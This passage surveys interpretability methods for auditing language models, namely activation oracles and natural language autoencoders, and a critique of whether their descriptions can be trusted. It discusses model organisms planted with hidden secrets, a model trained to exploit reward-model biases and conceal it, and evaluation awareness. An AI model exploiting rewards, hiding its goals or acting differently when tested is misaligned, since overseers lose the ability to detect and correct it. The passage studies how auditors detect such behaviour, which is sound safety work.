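Two newer methods avoid a fixed list of latents by having a language model describe an activation in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and after the second layer the researchers add an activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at each placeholder:

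$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The scaling keeps the addition at a manageable size but discards the length of $v_i$. The oracle learned from about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about hidden instructions or simple facts such as a review's tone, and in others it had to give the words just before or after the activation.

The researchers tested oracles on models with planted secrets, using prompts that the models answered without revealing the secrets. In 20 models that each hid a secret word, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internal activity. For models that secretly followed encoded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracles had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, so they predated the trait, as a dictionary trained before fine-tuning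 would.

An oracle can answer an open question such as "What is the model's goal?", so the auditor doesn't need labelled examples. But the question can influence the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. They also found that one oracle confidently invented an unrelated explanation for a reply about electronic locks. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tries to offset bias from the order of options by asking whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asking again with the options reversed.

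Similarly, when an oracle doesn't report a concept, the concept may be absent from the activation, or the oracle may be unable to put it into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes these two cases and describes blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles. A probe can help tell the cases apart, just as it can when a latent doesn't fire.

### Natural language autoencoders

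Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic removed the question. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. A verbalizer writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

$$\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2$$

where $AR$ is the reconstructor. A good description is therefore one from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. Nothing in this loss requires readable English. Both parts first learn from summaries written by Claude, and a penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to that style. The finished systems explain 60% to 80% of the variance.

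Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the model switched languages, which suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data in which prompts had been translated into English but their replies had not. It is hard to think of a question that would have led an oracle to this finding.

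The method also did well on a planted trait. The researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such biases. Agents with the autoencoder could do this without access to the training data. A dictionary trained on general text didn't reliably help. It had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea connecting them.

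This is one planted trait in one model, and the comparison was not quite equal. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it already knew the invented biases and may have supplied some of that knowledge itself instead of reading it from the activation. Describing an unaltered model's activations with the same verbalizer would test this. The choice of layer also mattered, since the output of an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the general idea.

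The descriptions often contain false details. Claims about the general theme of a text are more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recur over several tokens are more often true. The method also needs a lot of computation. Each description takes about 500 tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover more than about 10,000 tokens of a conversation. Sampling tokens could easily miss a trait that appears briefly in a long conversation.

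### Identifying an activation without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that accurate reconstruction can't show that a description is true. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The second part could then be false or missing without much effect on the reconstruction score. If the second part does change the reconstruction, its effect on the score depends on whether it brings the reconstruction closer to the original activation, not on whether it is true.

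Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that Anthropic recommends checking descriptions by other methods, but point out that this is hardest where auditors most need it. For example, nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that descriptions mention testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often after steering against that idea. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same pattern would appear if the activations being described only tracked whether a prompt looked artificial.

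The argument about the reconstruction score is sound, and much the same applies to dictionary labels, which testers usually score by how well they predict when a latent fires, not by what the latent does. The descriptions can still be useful. In the audit of the planted trait, a grader judged the agents' reports against a known answer, so success didn't depend on the reconstruction score. Audits of a larger set of planted traits would show how often such descriptions lead auditors to the right answer and how often they mislead them.

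Šekrst and Geld also propose a check for individual claims. Suppose a description of the flattering assistant includes the claim that it wants to please the user. The auditor replaces this with the claim that it wants to give a frank opinion, reconstructs an activation from each version and takes the difference. If the two activations are nearly identical, the reconstruction score is not evidence for the original claim. If they differ, the auditor can steer the assistant with the difference and see whether it criticises a bad poem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a model that had been giving even numbers to users who asked for odd ones. Steering with the difference made the model give odd numbers more often. This showed that the direction affected the choice, but the direction could represent either a belief about the reward or just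 an instruction to avoid even numbers.
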